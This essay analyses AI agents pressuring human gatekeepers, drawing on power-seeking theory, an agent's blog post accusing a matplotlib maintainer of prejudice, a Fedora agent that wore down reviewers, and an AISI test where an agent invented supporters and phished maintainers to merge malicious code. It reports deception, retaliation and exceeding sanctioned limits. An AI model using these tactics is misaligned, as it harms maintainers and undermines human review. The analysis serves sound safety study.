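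The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the main reply to these critics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answered Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

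Such clean comparisons are rare, as Tarsney acknowledges, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other two should choose the first power, which guarantees a outcome it is happy with, while the second gives it only an 80% chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the three should choose the second, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. Neither power is greater for every agent, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose just from knowing that it seeks power.

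Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like the present one, where nobody has such a chance and pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. An agent arguing over a pull request is in the second situation.

One of Tarsney's closing remarks applies closely to gatekeepers. If a group of friends will go along with any pizza topping that one of them suggests, each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Once they want different toppings and won't defer to each other, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because one person can secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. A maintainer's veto is rivalrous in this way, since the agent can force its code in only if the maintainer can no longer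 keep it out.

### A narrower goal, with a lower bar

Pressuring a gatekeeper is a much narrower goal than self-preservation or acquiring resources, which are useful at most stages of most tasks. Pressure helps only when a person's decision blocks the task, or soon might, and that person could still change the decision. Shaming also needs readers, and a target who cares what they think.

Pressure is also hard to reuse. An agent can spend money saved on one task on the next, but shaming one maintainer mainly affects that maintainer's decisions. So it makes sense to call pressure convergent only conditionally. Agents with very different tasks could all have a reason to use it, but only if a human refusal blocks each task and they have no better option.

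The claim that a blocked agent might pressure someone is also easier to defend than the arguments Gallow and Thorstad criticize. Those arguments try to show that AI systems would seek power to the point of catastrophe, and much of the criticism is about whether they would go that far. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system might similarly seek power, but not to the point of exterminating anyone.

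That reply is less reassuring when the possible harm is a blog post attacking someone. A modest concern for people may stop an agent from killing them but not from embarrassing one of them, just as many people who would never rob a bank have written a cruel review.

Thorstad offers some evidence that language models give weight to harm. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research, the model refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it. It is weak evidence that an agent would recognize a small harm that arises during a task, especially if the agent has already described the harm to itself as holding someone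 accountable.

### Pressure and retaliation

If the refusal is final, an accusation has no chance of changing the decision and can only be retaliation. Shaming is then worth −0.01 in the simple model, even if harm has no weight, because it takes effort and gains the agent nothing, so an agent concerned only with the blocked task should stop.

Punishing a final refusal can still benefit the agent if it deters later refusals. Suppose the agent expects to submit 20 more requests, each worth 1, and the attack would raise each one's chance of success by 0.25 percentage points. The total gain is 0.05, or 0.04 after subtracting 0.01 for the effort, which is the same as shaming was worth when the decision was still open. The attack deters the maintainers who handle later requests only if they know about it, connect it with the agent and expect it to happen again.

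Maintainers may instead start closing the agent's requests on sight. If each request loses half a percentage point as a result, the attack is worth −0.11. Both the gain and the loss depend on small changes in other people's behavior, which an agent has little way to estimate in advance.

Deterrence also has a timing problem, because a threat is meant to prevent a refusal, but the agent can carry it out only after one. By then, carrying it out has some downside for the agent and cannot undo the refusal. If there are no later refusals to deter, an agent that reconsiders at every step will not carry out the threat, and a maintainer who knows this has no reason to fear it.

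Gallow discusses two theories of rational planning. A "sophisticated" agent plans on the assumption that it will do whatever seems best at each later stage. A "resolute" agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it, even when a later step no longer benefits it. If that plan includes punishing anyone who refuses, the resolute agent will punish them.

Bostrom suggests that an agent could also make its commitments believable by adopting a final goal of keeping its earlier commitments and letting others verify that it has this goal. He had mutually beneficial deals in mind, but the same method would work for threats. An OpenClaw agent could attempt a crude version by writing in its personality file that it never backs down. But maintainers can't normally see that file, so the line would deter them only if the agent made it public and they believed it.

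Punishment can also be a goal in itself. A diner may write a furious review of a restaurant in a city they will never visit again, with no thought of improving the service. Similarly, an agent whose training or instructions lead it to retaliate against every slight may attack even when it has no chance of changing the decision. The simple model can include this by adding a value for the punishment, but then the agent's goal of finishing the task no longer explains the attack.

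A single post often fits more than one of these explanations, as the accusation in the matplotlib case does. If an agent keeps targeting the person after accepting that the decision is final, the explanation is more likely to be deterrence or punishment for its own sake.

### Disposable identities

Publicly shaming someone may take much less effort and carry much less risk for an agent than for a person. A programmer who publicly accuses a maintainer of bigotry spends an evening writing the post and risks their own reputation, since colleagues and future employers may read it and other projects may become wary of them. An agent can write the post in minutes, and may publish it from an account that somebody created last week and that has little reputation to lose.

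*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for markets in which AI agents sell services. Reputation in the model is a kind of capital, because a good rating backed by a long record attracts more business. At each point the agent can work honestly and preserve that capital, or cheat once, take what it can and start again from a worse position. Honesty is the better choice for the agent only if it would lose more by starting again than it would gain by cheating. That loss is smaller when a new identity is easy to get. The paper builds on older research into online pseudonyms, which found that reputation constrains people much less when they can easily replace their names.

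Their model concerns cheating customers, but the comparison also applies to shaming. Suppose a programmer who has contributed to open-source projects for ten years would lose standing worth 0.3 by attacking a maintainer. The attack is worth 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.3, or −0.26, even if the programmer doesn't care about the maintainer. An agent with a ten-day-old account, like the one in the matplotlib case, has almost no standing to lose, so its attack is still worth close to 0.04.

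Gatta and colleagues stress that even when creating a new identity costs almost nothing, rebuilding the business attached to the old one can take a long time. An agent with hundreds of accepted contributions would lose the trust that came with them if it started over under a new name, so reputation restrains established agents more than new ones.

The agent's choice also depends largely on what counts as a loss for it. Bostrom noted that software agents can copy themselves, so preserving any one copy need not matter much to them. Losing an account matters even less if the operator can move the agent's files to another one. The operator may risk their own reputation, especially if they use their real name, but that risk affects the agent's choice only if its training or instructions give it some weight.

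Identities that are easy to replace also make it harder for an agent to deter refusals, because it loses its reputation for punishing them when it changes its name. An agent that changes accounts after each attack can still hurt the maintainer who refused it, but the next maintainer will see only a newcomer with no history of attacks.

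## How a public moral accusation puts pressure on a decision

Whether shaming a gatekeeper can get a task finished depends on how the gatekeeper and readers of the accusation react. The post against Scott Shambaugh is a useful example because he quoted much of it and wrote at length about how it affected him. Psychologists and political scientists have studied some of the same techniques in disputes between humans.

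### The accusation, move by move

The agent began by denying that its request was refused for technical reasons. In the passages that The Shamblog quotes, it wrote that the request was closed "Not because it was wrong. Not because it broke anything." The final version broke nothing in matplotlib's tests, although the first version did. Under the heading "When Performance Meets Prejudice", the agent said the request was closed because Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

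The accusation presents a shared rule as Shambaugh's personal prejudice. The rule allowed AI-written code if a person could show that they understood it. In a dispute about the rule, Shambaugh can cite it, explain it or ask the other maintainers to decide. Once he is accused of prejudice, citing the rule looks like an excuse, and the most obvious way to disprove the charge is to accept the code.

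The rule was also only part of the reason for the refusal, because matplotlib had reserved the task for newcomers. A reader who knew this would probably find the refusal much less scandalous. In its second post about the affair, Rathbun summed up the refusal as "Purely based on contributor identity" and never mentioned newcomers. Rathbun had that information, because the plans it listed on February 10 included looking for more tasks with the "good first issue" label.

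The agent then explained the supposed prejudice as fear. It wrote that its code had "threatened" Shambaugh and attributed a thought to him in quotation marks: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" This is the clearest invention in the passages he quotes, since the agent could not have known what he was thinking. Information available to the agent suggests that he was not trying to keep the work for himself, because he had found the speedup and written it up for someone else to implement.

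A claim about motive is hard to answer because no fact about the code can disprove it. If Shambaugh denies feeling threatened, a hostile reader can take the denial as more insecurity, and if he stays silent, the agent's explanation is the only one available. The claim also makes his later objections easier to dismiss. When the maintainers later concluded that the speedup was too fragile to be worth having, anyone who already believed Shambaugh was insecure could call that conclusion a pretext.

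The agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy by presenting his own performance improvements as evidence of a double standard. A long record of such work would normally be a good reason to trust his judgment. The accusation instead makes merging the code look like the only way for him to be consistent.

Across five studies, *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) found that people take someone's condemnation of a bad act as a sign that the person doesn't do it, and find this more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who simply lied about their own conduct, but did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned. People therefore seem to resent the false impression more than the inconsistency.

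By that standard Shambaugh was not a hypocrite. He had never condemned performance improvements, and his own were public, which is how the agent found them. But a reader who sees only that his speedup was accepted and the agent's larger one was not may well suspect a double standard. The agent created that suspicion in one line, while Shambaugh needed several paragraphs to answer it by explaining how matplotlib recruits beginners. He called this imbalance the "bullshit asymmetry principle", meaning that refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making it.

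The agent also used personal details from elsewhere on the internet to tell Shambaugh that he was "better than this". This was the closest the post came to an offer, because it suggested that he could regain the agent's good opinion by changing his mind. It also showed him that the agent had been looking into his life. Shambaugh went on to ask what an agent could make him do if it found something actually damaging.

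Next, the agent widened the dispute, writing "This isn't just about one closed PR" and calling the future of AI-assisted development the real issue. Few people care whether a line of plotting code runs a few microseconds faster, but many have strong opinions about AI at work, so the broader cause can attract a larger audience. It also makes refusing harder for Shambaugh, because he now has to defend every project that turns agents away.

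But a public accusation also makes it harder to give in. Merging the change would have been a small exception before the post, but afterwards it would have looked like an admission that matplotlib's rule was discriminatory. The people running other agents could then have held the maintainers to that admission. An agent that wanted only this one merge would probably have done better to keep the dispute small.

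The agent also asked its readers to choose between letting "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" decide out of prejudice and judging code on its merits. This leaves out the maintainers' actual position, that judging code takes volunteers' time and they may choose how to spend it. The appeal also makes the dispute harder to settle quietly, because strangers are now waiting for a decision and may see anything Shambaugh does, including nothing, as an answer.

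### The steps from an accusation to a changed decision

For an accusation like this to get code merged, people have to read it, and enough of them have to believe it and think less of the target. Their opinion has to cause the target some harm, such as lost professional standing or an evening spent writing replies. The target must also be able to end that harm by reversing the decision, and must prefer doing so to enduring the harm.

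If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of succeeding, the accusation would work about 6% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a post could do well at one step and still have little chance overall. The earlier steps aren't always needed, though, because a target who fears a hostile audience may give in before there is one, even if most readers would have taken their side.

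### Finding an audience

Researchers have the most data on whether moral language spreads. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted the words in each tweet, such as "hate", that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional one was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for factors such as how many followers the user had. Words that were only on the moral list made little or no difference.

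Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced those results from the original data and then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. They found the effect in only two, and in one of those it disappeared once they adjusted for the same factors as the original study. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share tweets because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted sharing in four of the six collections, and in five it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words alone.

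The original effect has held up better since then, though at a smaller size. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages and found a 15% increase in shares per moral-emotional word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the estimate was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%. At that rate, three more such words would go with about 40% more shares, which is many for a post that already has an audience but very few for a post with five readers.

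Pooling more studies does not fully answer the objection about the letters, because a correlation can be consistent across studies without being causal. Experiments are more helpful. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found in experiments that moral-emotional wording affects what people say they would share. They also found that people who shared such messages seemed more loyal to their own political side, but the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to.

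The 2017 study found that moral-emotional language spread more strongly among people with the same politics, at least for gun control and climate change. If disputes about AI work similarly, the agent's accusation would have spread most easily among people who already thought maintainers were unfair to AI. A maintainer might not care much what those people think. Maintainers probably care most about the respect of colleagues, employers and other contributors, many of whom have their own reasons to dislike large amounts of machine-written code.

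Blaming an individual may help an accusation spread. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) studied 189,872 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. On topics where people tend to blame individuals, such as misconduct by a police officer, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts. The increase was only 4% for disputes over education policy, where people tend to blame the system. For gender-based violence, where blame was mixed, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 16% fewer reposts.

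This fits the agent's decision to write about Scott Shambaugh rather than matplotlib's contribution policy. But Li and colleagues compared different topics, not different descriptions of the same event. They also noted that moderation on Weibo may hold back posts about failures of the system, so moderation may explain part of the gap.

### Turning readers against the target

Attention can hurt the accuser as well as the target. Condemnation may also grow when people believe that others share it. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* describes a study in which 237 Japanese students read short descriptions of people breaking norms, such as wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. The students rated their own outrage and estimated how many of their fellow citizens would condemn the person. Punitive emotions were stronger when students believed that others shared their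 condemnation.

Sawaoka and Monin (2018) found an effect in the other direction in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage*. Across six studies, 3,377 participants saw a racist, sexist or unpatriotic post with angry replies and gave their impression of one of the people replying. The same reply made a worse impression when many others had replied similarly, because the pile-on made participants feel more sympathy for the person who wrote the post.

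The two findings are compatible. Someone can be angry at an offender and still think the crowd has gone too far, so more outrage does not always help the accuser. The offenders in Sawaoka and Monin's studies had actually written something offensive. A volunteer who closed a pull request under a published policy would presumably attract sympathy sooner.

Outrage may also fade with repetition. The psychologists Daniel Effron and William Brady propose that hearing about the same transgression repeatedly dulls people's emotional response, which can make them condemn it less (abstract reproduced in Lewis, 2025, *Normalizing*). They describe this as one of two competing processes, so a story going viral could increase or reduce condemnation overall.

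### Getting the target to give in

The target's decision depends on how much harm they expect from the accusation, which may be more than it would actually cause. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular messages, and asked other people to judge the same messages. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported. Further experiments showed that overestimating individuals' outrage leads people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group. The observers were not under attack, but people probably don't read hostile messages more calmly when the messages are about them.

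There is less research on whether accusations change behavior, and most of it concerns milder methods. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, combined over 400 studies of moral reminders, which governments, companies and charities use to encourage behavior such as honesty and giving. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 59th percentile if the outcome follows a bell curve. The reminders significantly backfired in 12% of the studies, and were more likely to backfire when they told people what others think they ought to do.

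A reminder to pay one's taxes is very different from a public attack on a named person, so these figures are weak evidence of how often shaming works. The backfiring is perhaps more relevant, because the agent's post was largely about what Shambaugh ought to do. In the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact especially when combined with social norms*, Sylvia Xu, who led another analysis of such studies, suggests that moralising about an already polarised subject may also make people feel that their identity is under threat. This is still a hypothesis, which Xu plans to study next.

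The closest research on public shaming is about governments. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to test whether governments behave better after the United Nations, the news media or campaign groups publicly criticize their human rights abuses. Many governments improved protections for political rights afterwards, but they rarely reduced killings, torture and similar abuses, and some committed more of them. Hafner-Burton suggested that some governments lack the control to stop such violence, and that others use it to offset the concessions they have made.

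A volunteer programmer is not much like a government, and has far less power to ignore critics. Still, the study raises the possibility that the target of an accusation may concede something visible and become stricter elsewhere. A count of merged pull requests would miss this. For example, a maintainer might respond to an accusation with a longer and kinder explanation, then propose a rule that automatically closes all requests from agents.

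Shambaugh didn't concede, but he spent hours that day drafting a public reply, and he worried that a future employer might ask ChatGPT to review his application and read that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. On The Shamblog he called himself "uniquely well-prepared" for such an attack. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, which left an attacker with less to use.

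These advantages would have affected different steps. His quick reply gave readers another account to believe, while his knowledge of agents made the post less frightening. A maintainer who believed that the author was human, or who had no time to answer, might have responded differently. But how much his preparation mattered is hard to know, because the other maintainers supported the refusal and a less prepared person might also have kept the request closed.

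### How readers reacted

Shambaugh nevertheless thought the accusation was persuading some readers. He wrote on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his own account or the full GitHub thread. He did not blame the readers who sided with the agent, because he found its post well made and thought nobody has time to check every claim they read.

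This is weak evidence of persuasion. Shambaugh reported an impression and did not describe a count, a sample or a rule for deciding which comments sided with the agent. One reader of his blog mocked him for fighting with software when nobody was there, which criticizes Shambaugh but hardly supports the agent. People who comment also differ from people who only read, and a few of them can write a large share of the comments. As the target, Shambaugh may also have noticed hostile comments more than friendly ones.

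The difference between the two groups of readers has another possible explanation. People who share a direct link to an agent's blog may already be sympathetic to agents, and so may their followers. In that case, the readers would have sided with the agent whichever account they saw first. Some people also took the agent's side after seeing Shambaugh's version. A commenter under his article wrote that they considered the agents victims.

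A simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see the agent's post, Shambaugh's account or the full thread, then ask each group who had behaved badly and whether they would trust Shambaugh with a decision about their own code. It is reasonable to believe that the post persuaded some people, but without such an experiment there is no good estimate of how many.

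Others soon repeated the estimate with less qualification. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that roughly a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side, without saying that these were only the comments Shambaugh had seen. An OpenClaw agent called Ember referred to a "25% persuasion rate" in a comment that its owner posted under Shambaugh's article.

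Even an accurate figure would show only part of what the agent needed, because Matplotlib's maintainers do not put pull requests to a public vote. There is no sign that the commenters who sided with the agent influenced the maintainers.

### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

Journalists trying to report the attack accurately introduced some of the errors in the public record. On Friday, February 13, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with fabricated quotations from Shambaugh's blog. One was a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* confirmed that the sentence did not appear on his blog.

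The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, said he had been working in bed with a fever. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, he first tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post with an experimental AI tool, which refused because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words and did not check it against the original. Edwards said he and his co-author had written the article itself.

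Shambaugh had suspected that ChatGPT made up the quotations because it couldn't open the page on his blog, which blocks AI programs from collecting its text. The guess was sensible but apparently wrong, since Edwards had given ChatGPT the text.

The invented quotations were probably harder to notice because they were not hostile and were close to things Shambaugh really believed. An editor has little reason to question a sentence in which the victim of an attack worries about AI. A false quotation like this harms its subject less than an accusation of bigotry, but it still makes it harder for later readers to establish what the person said.

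Ars Technica took the article down the same Friday, according to 404 Media, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published an apology that Sunday. The site said the story did not meet its standards, and Shambaugh reported that some people wrongly took this to mean the attack on him had not happened as described. He asked the site to restore the text and say exactly what was wrong with it.

The Decoder made a smaller error of the same kind when it reported that the agent's code was not up to standard. The maintainers had objected to the speedup itself. The error favors Shambaugh because it makes the refusal look like a judgment on the quality of the agent's work.

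Ars Technica also came under reputational pressure, which worked quickly. More than 1,300 comments appeared under its statement. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards by the end of February. Shambaugh thought the pressure on the site was justified. The complaint was true, anyone could check it by searching his blog, and the site had a reputation to protect and an obvious way to put things right. When Shambaugh compared the two cases, MJ Rathbun's operator was still anonymous, so nobody could put similar pressure on them.

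## Pressure in comment threads: repeated argument and invented supporters

An AI agent can also pressure a maintainer without publishing an attack. It can answer every objection until the maintainer gives up, or use extra accounts to fake other people's support for its request. Like shaming, these tactics can change a decision without giving the maintainer a better reason to change it, but they don't require a moral accusation or an audience beyond the maintainer. In 2026, an agent got a faulty change into a Linux installer after answering the maintainer's objections, and another invented a reviewer to vouch for malicious code.

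### The Fedora installer fix

Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux-based operating system Fedora, wrote to the project's mailing lists on May 27, 2026, about a contributor who seemed to be using an AI agent to resolve bug reports. The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs it had no power to fix and had closed others with comments that mostly repeated the original report. Williamson wrote that it had also submitted incorrect fixes to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and answered objections with machine-written justifications "that eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

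The change made the installer preserve a particular startup setting, and the agent said this would fix a bug that made installation fail. The setting seems to have been unrelated to the bug. Eric Sandeen read the relevant Linux kernel code and could not tell where the claim about avoiding a crash came from, unless the model had made it up. By May 28 the Anaconda team had reverted the change. According to a later exchange on the Fedora list, a team member then found that version 45.5 of the installer, released two days earlier, already contained two of the account's pull requests, and suggested withdrawing that version as a precaution.

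Joe Brockmeier's article for the Linux news site LWN, *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), opens with a list of things agents in general can do for a user, including complaining about rejection. Williamson's list of problems with the Fedora account includes no such complaint, and nothing like the accusation of prejudice in the matplotlib case.

Later on May 27, a message from the account owner's address said that someone had compromised his credentials, that he had not been running the agent, and that he had regained control. It gave a GitHub account as his official one. Williamson pointed out that the account was an hour old and that the message did not read like the owner's earlier emails. He suspected that a language model had written or helped write the message.

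Williamson saw three possibilities. The owner might be telling the truth, he might have been running the agent all along, or an attacker might still control his email and other accounts. Williamson did not choose between them, and he stressed that nothing he had found looked outright malicious. The earliest suspicious action he found was on April 7, but the owner's record on Fedora's bug tracker went back to at least 2016.

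In a Hacker News discussion of Brockmeier's article, one commenter called the case an early experiment by an attacker using an agent to build trust, and argued that the agent was obeying orders, "the exact opposite of running amok". Others replied that this was far from clear, and that a careless owner could explain the same facts. The attacker theory is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that settled it. The case is weak evidence that agents wear reviewers down on their own initiative, because whoever controlled the account could have told the agent to keep answering.

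It is also uncertain how much pressure the maintainer felt. The word "overwhelmed" came from Williamson, who read the exchange afterwards. But Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, wrote on the Fedora list that the team had spent a lot of time reviewing what looked like the work of an eager newcomer. He described the replies as a bit weird but plausible, with "no arguing or ignoring our questions". If Kolman is right, the agent may have misled the team more than it pressured them.

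### How repeated answers can work

Persistence can make refusing less worthwhile. In the earlier example, keeping a change out is worth 5 to the maintainer and letting it in is worth 2. Suppose each further round of discussion reduces the value of refusing by 1. If the maintainer expects four more rounds, refusing is worth only 1, which is less than the 2 from merging, so they may merge the change while still thinking it is wrong. The rounds they have already sat through don't affect this calculation, because merging won't give them that time back. The pressure comes from the expectation of more replies, which an agent can easily create because it can write a reply in seconds and doesn't get tired.

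The maintainer can close the request and stop reading the replies. If that lowers the value of refusing by only 0.5, to 4.5, the tactic fails. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion wrote that in the projects they knew, overwhelming a maintainer would get a contributor banned rather than get their code merged. Repeated argument therefore works best on a maintainer who feels obliged to answer, perhaps because the replies are polite and the contributor seems new.

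Repeated argument can also succeed because the maintainer makes a mistake. Suppose each wrong but plausible explanation has a 5% chance of convincing the maintainer. After ten independent attempts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has succeeded. A maintainer who merges the code for this reason believes it is right, so the agent has misled them, knowingly or not, rather than coerced them. This fits Kolman's description better than a maintainer giving in from exhaustion does.

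The Context (2026), a commentary on the Fedora case, argues that sending work back for revision gives reviewers leverage only over people, who fear rejection and a damaged reputation. An agent has no such fear and can keep producing rebuttals. But *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analyzed 33,707 pull requests by coding agents and found that the agents often abandoned a request after subjective feedback. Those agents were older than the one at Fedora. Persistence also probably depends on the setup as well as the model, since an agent will not reply to comments if nobody has told it to check for them.

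### Invented supporters in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking agents to break into a simulated network and find hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released on August 4, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

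In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 apparently mistook an unrelated public open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, which a maintainer had to approve. The agent researched the maintainers and emailed them under false names to persuade them to accept the change. It also created a second GitHub account and used it to pose as another person and endorse the code.

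A member of the public then warned in the thread that the change contained malware. The agent denied this from its first account, then used its second to say it had reviewed the code and seen no malware. From the first account, it thanked the second for the "independent verification". Willison reproduced a summary of the model's reasoning, in which the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the supporting comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

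The maintainer refused the change. The agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that, according to AISI, agents in cases documented earlier by the evaluator METR tried to deceive automated graders, not people.

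The invented reviewer could have helped because independent agreement is good evidence. Suppose a maintainer thinks a change is equally likely to be safe or malicious, and that a competent stranger would approve 90% of safe changes and 30% of malicious ones. One stranger's approval raises the probability that the change is safe from 50% to 75%, and a second independent approval raises it to 90%. If the contributor controls both accounts, the approvals would have appeared whether or not the change was safe, so the probability should stay at 50%. The comment could help the agent only if the maintainer believed someone else wrote it, which explains the attention to timing.

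Apparent agreement also puts social pressure on a maintainer. Maintainers routinely refuse individual contributors, but they may feel unreasonable or expect more complaints when they refuse a request that several people support. Inventing supporters is deception, and it creates this pressure only if the maintainer believes the supporters are real.

### What the test conditions explain

AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from the published instructions that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. A commenter on his post quoted a line that told the agents to keep trying other methods if their first approach failed. In some runs, AISI had also accidentally given the agents instructions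 that made the task seem impossible by the intended route.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is similarly sceptical in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several developers have used unauthorised methods when these looked useful.

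Mitchell's explanation accounts for much of the incident, because deception is an ordinary part of hacking and nobody had told the agents to avoid it. But AISI never told them to deceive anyone either, and in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The incident shows that an agent can think of inventing supporters and actually do it to pressure a real maintainer, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary programming job would do so.

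The agent may also have thought the maintainer was fictional. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, but the agent still appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this belief mattered. They resumed the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to do so in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told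 it not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it treated a profile that invited contributions as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the account, although real maintainers often invite contributions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the invalid arguments they found all supported continuing with the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also lists motivated reasoning among the problems behind the incident. A mistaken belief that the target was fictional is only a partial excuse, since the model kept attacking when it had good evidence that the target was real.

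Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 0% to 8%. One of those six, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, created a false identity in 27% of its runs but then influenced a human reviewer in only 6%, perhaps because it often ran out of space for its reasoning.

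*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) counts even opening a request and asking the maintainer to merge it as "influencing a reviewer," so the published rates don't show how often models pressed a reviewer who had already refused. GPT-6 Astra sometimes went further and tried again under new identities, or sent harmless contributions before the malicious one. It usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may act differently with real people.

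Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the lower rates may not reflect better behavior outside tests. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as trouble opening an account. How easily an agent can invent supporters depends on how easily it can get accounts for them.

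### The XZ Utils precedent

People used similar methods before AI agents could. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, compression tools included in most Linux systems, largely alone as an unpaid hobby. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor called Jia Tan began sending harmless patches in 2021. In the spring of 2022, correspondents using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share or hand over the work. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems limited what he could do.

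Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used them. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it that March, before it had spread widely. Investigators generally suspect that someone invented Kumar and Ens to help Jia Tan, since the names appear almost nowhere else online, but nobody has publicly established who was behind any of the three.

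If that suspicion is right, the campaign combined persistence with false agreement. Its goal was also larger than one merge, since a contributor who becomes a maintainer no longer has to persuade someone else to accept each change.

Kolman wrote that an automated attempt at an attack might look very similar to the Fedora account's activity, with a newcomer slowly earning trust through harmless changes, but he did not claim that the account was preparing one. *The Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI* contrasts the days that the Fedora agent needed with two and a half years of human effort, apparently a reference to XZ Utils. The contrast makes the agent sound more effective than it was. It got some changes merged, including a useless one, but never gained control of the installer.

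The XZ messages are also closer to shaming than the 2026 cases, because they criticized Collin's conduct. They suggested that he was failing the people who relied on his work. The Fedora agent defended its code, and the AISI agent's second account vouched for code, but neither said that the maintainer was a bad person for refusing.

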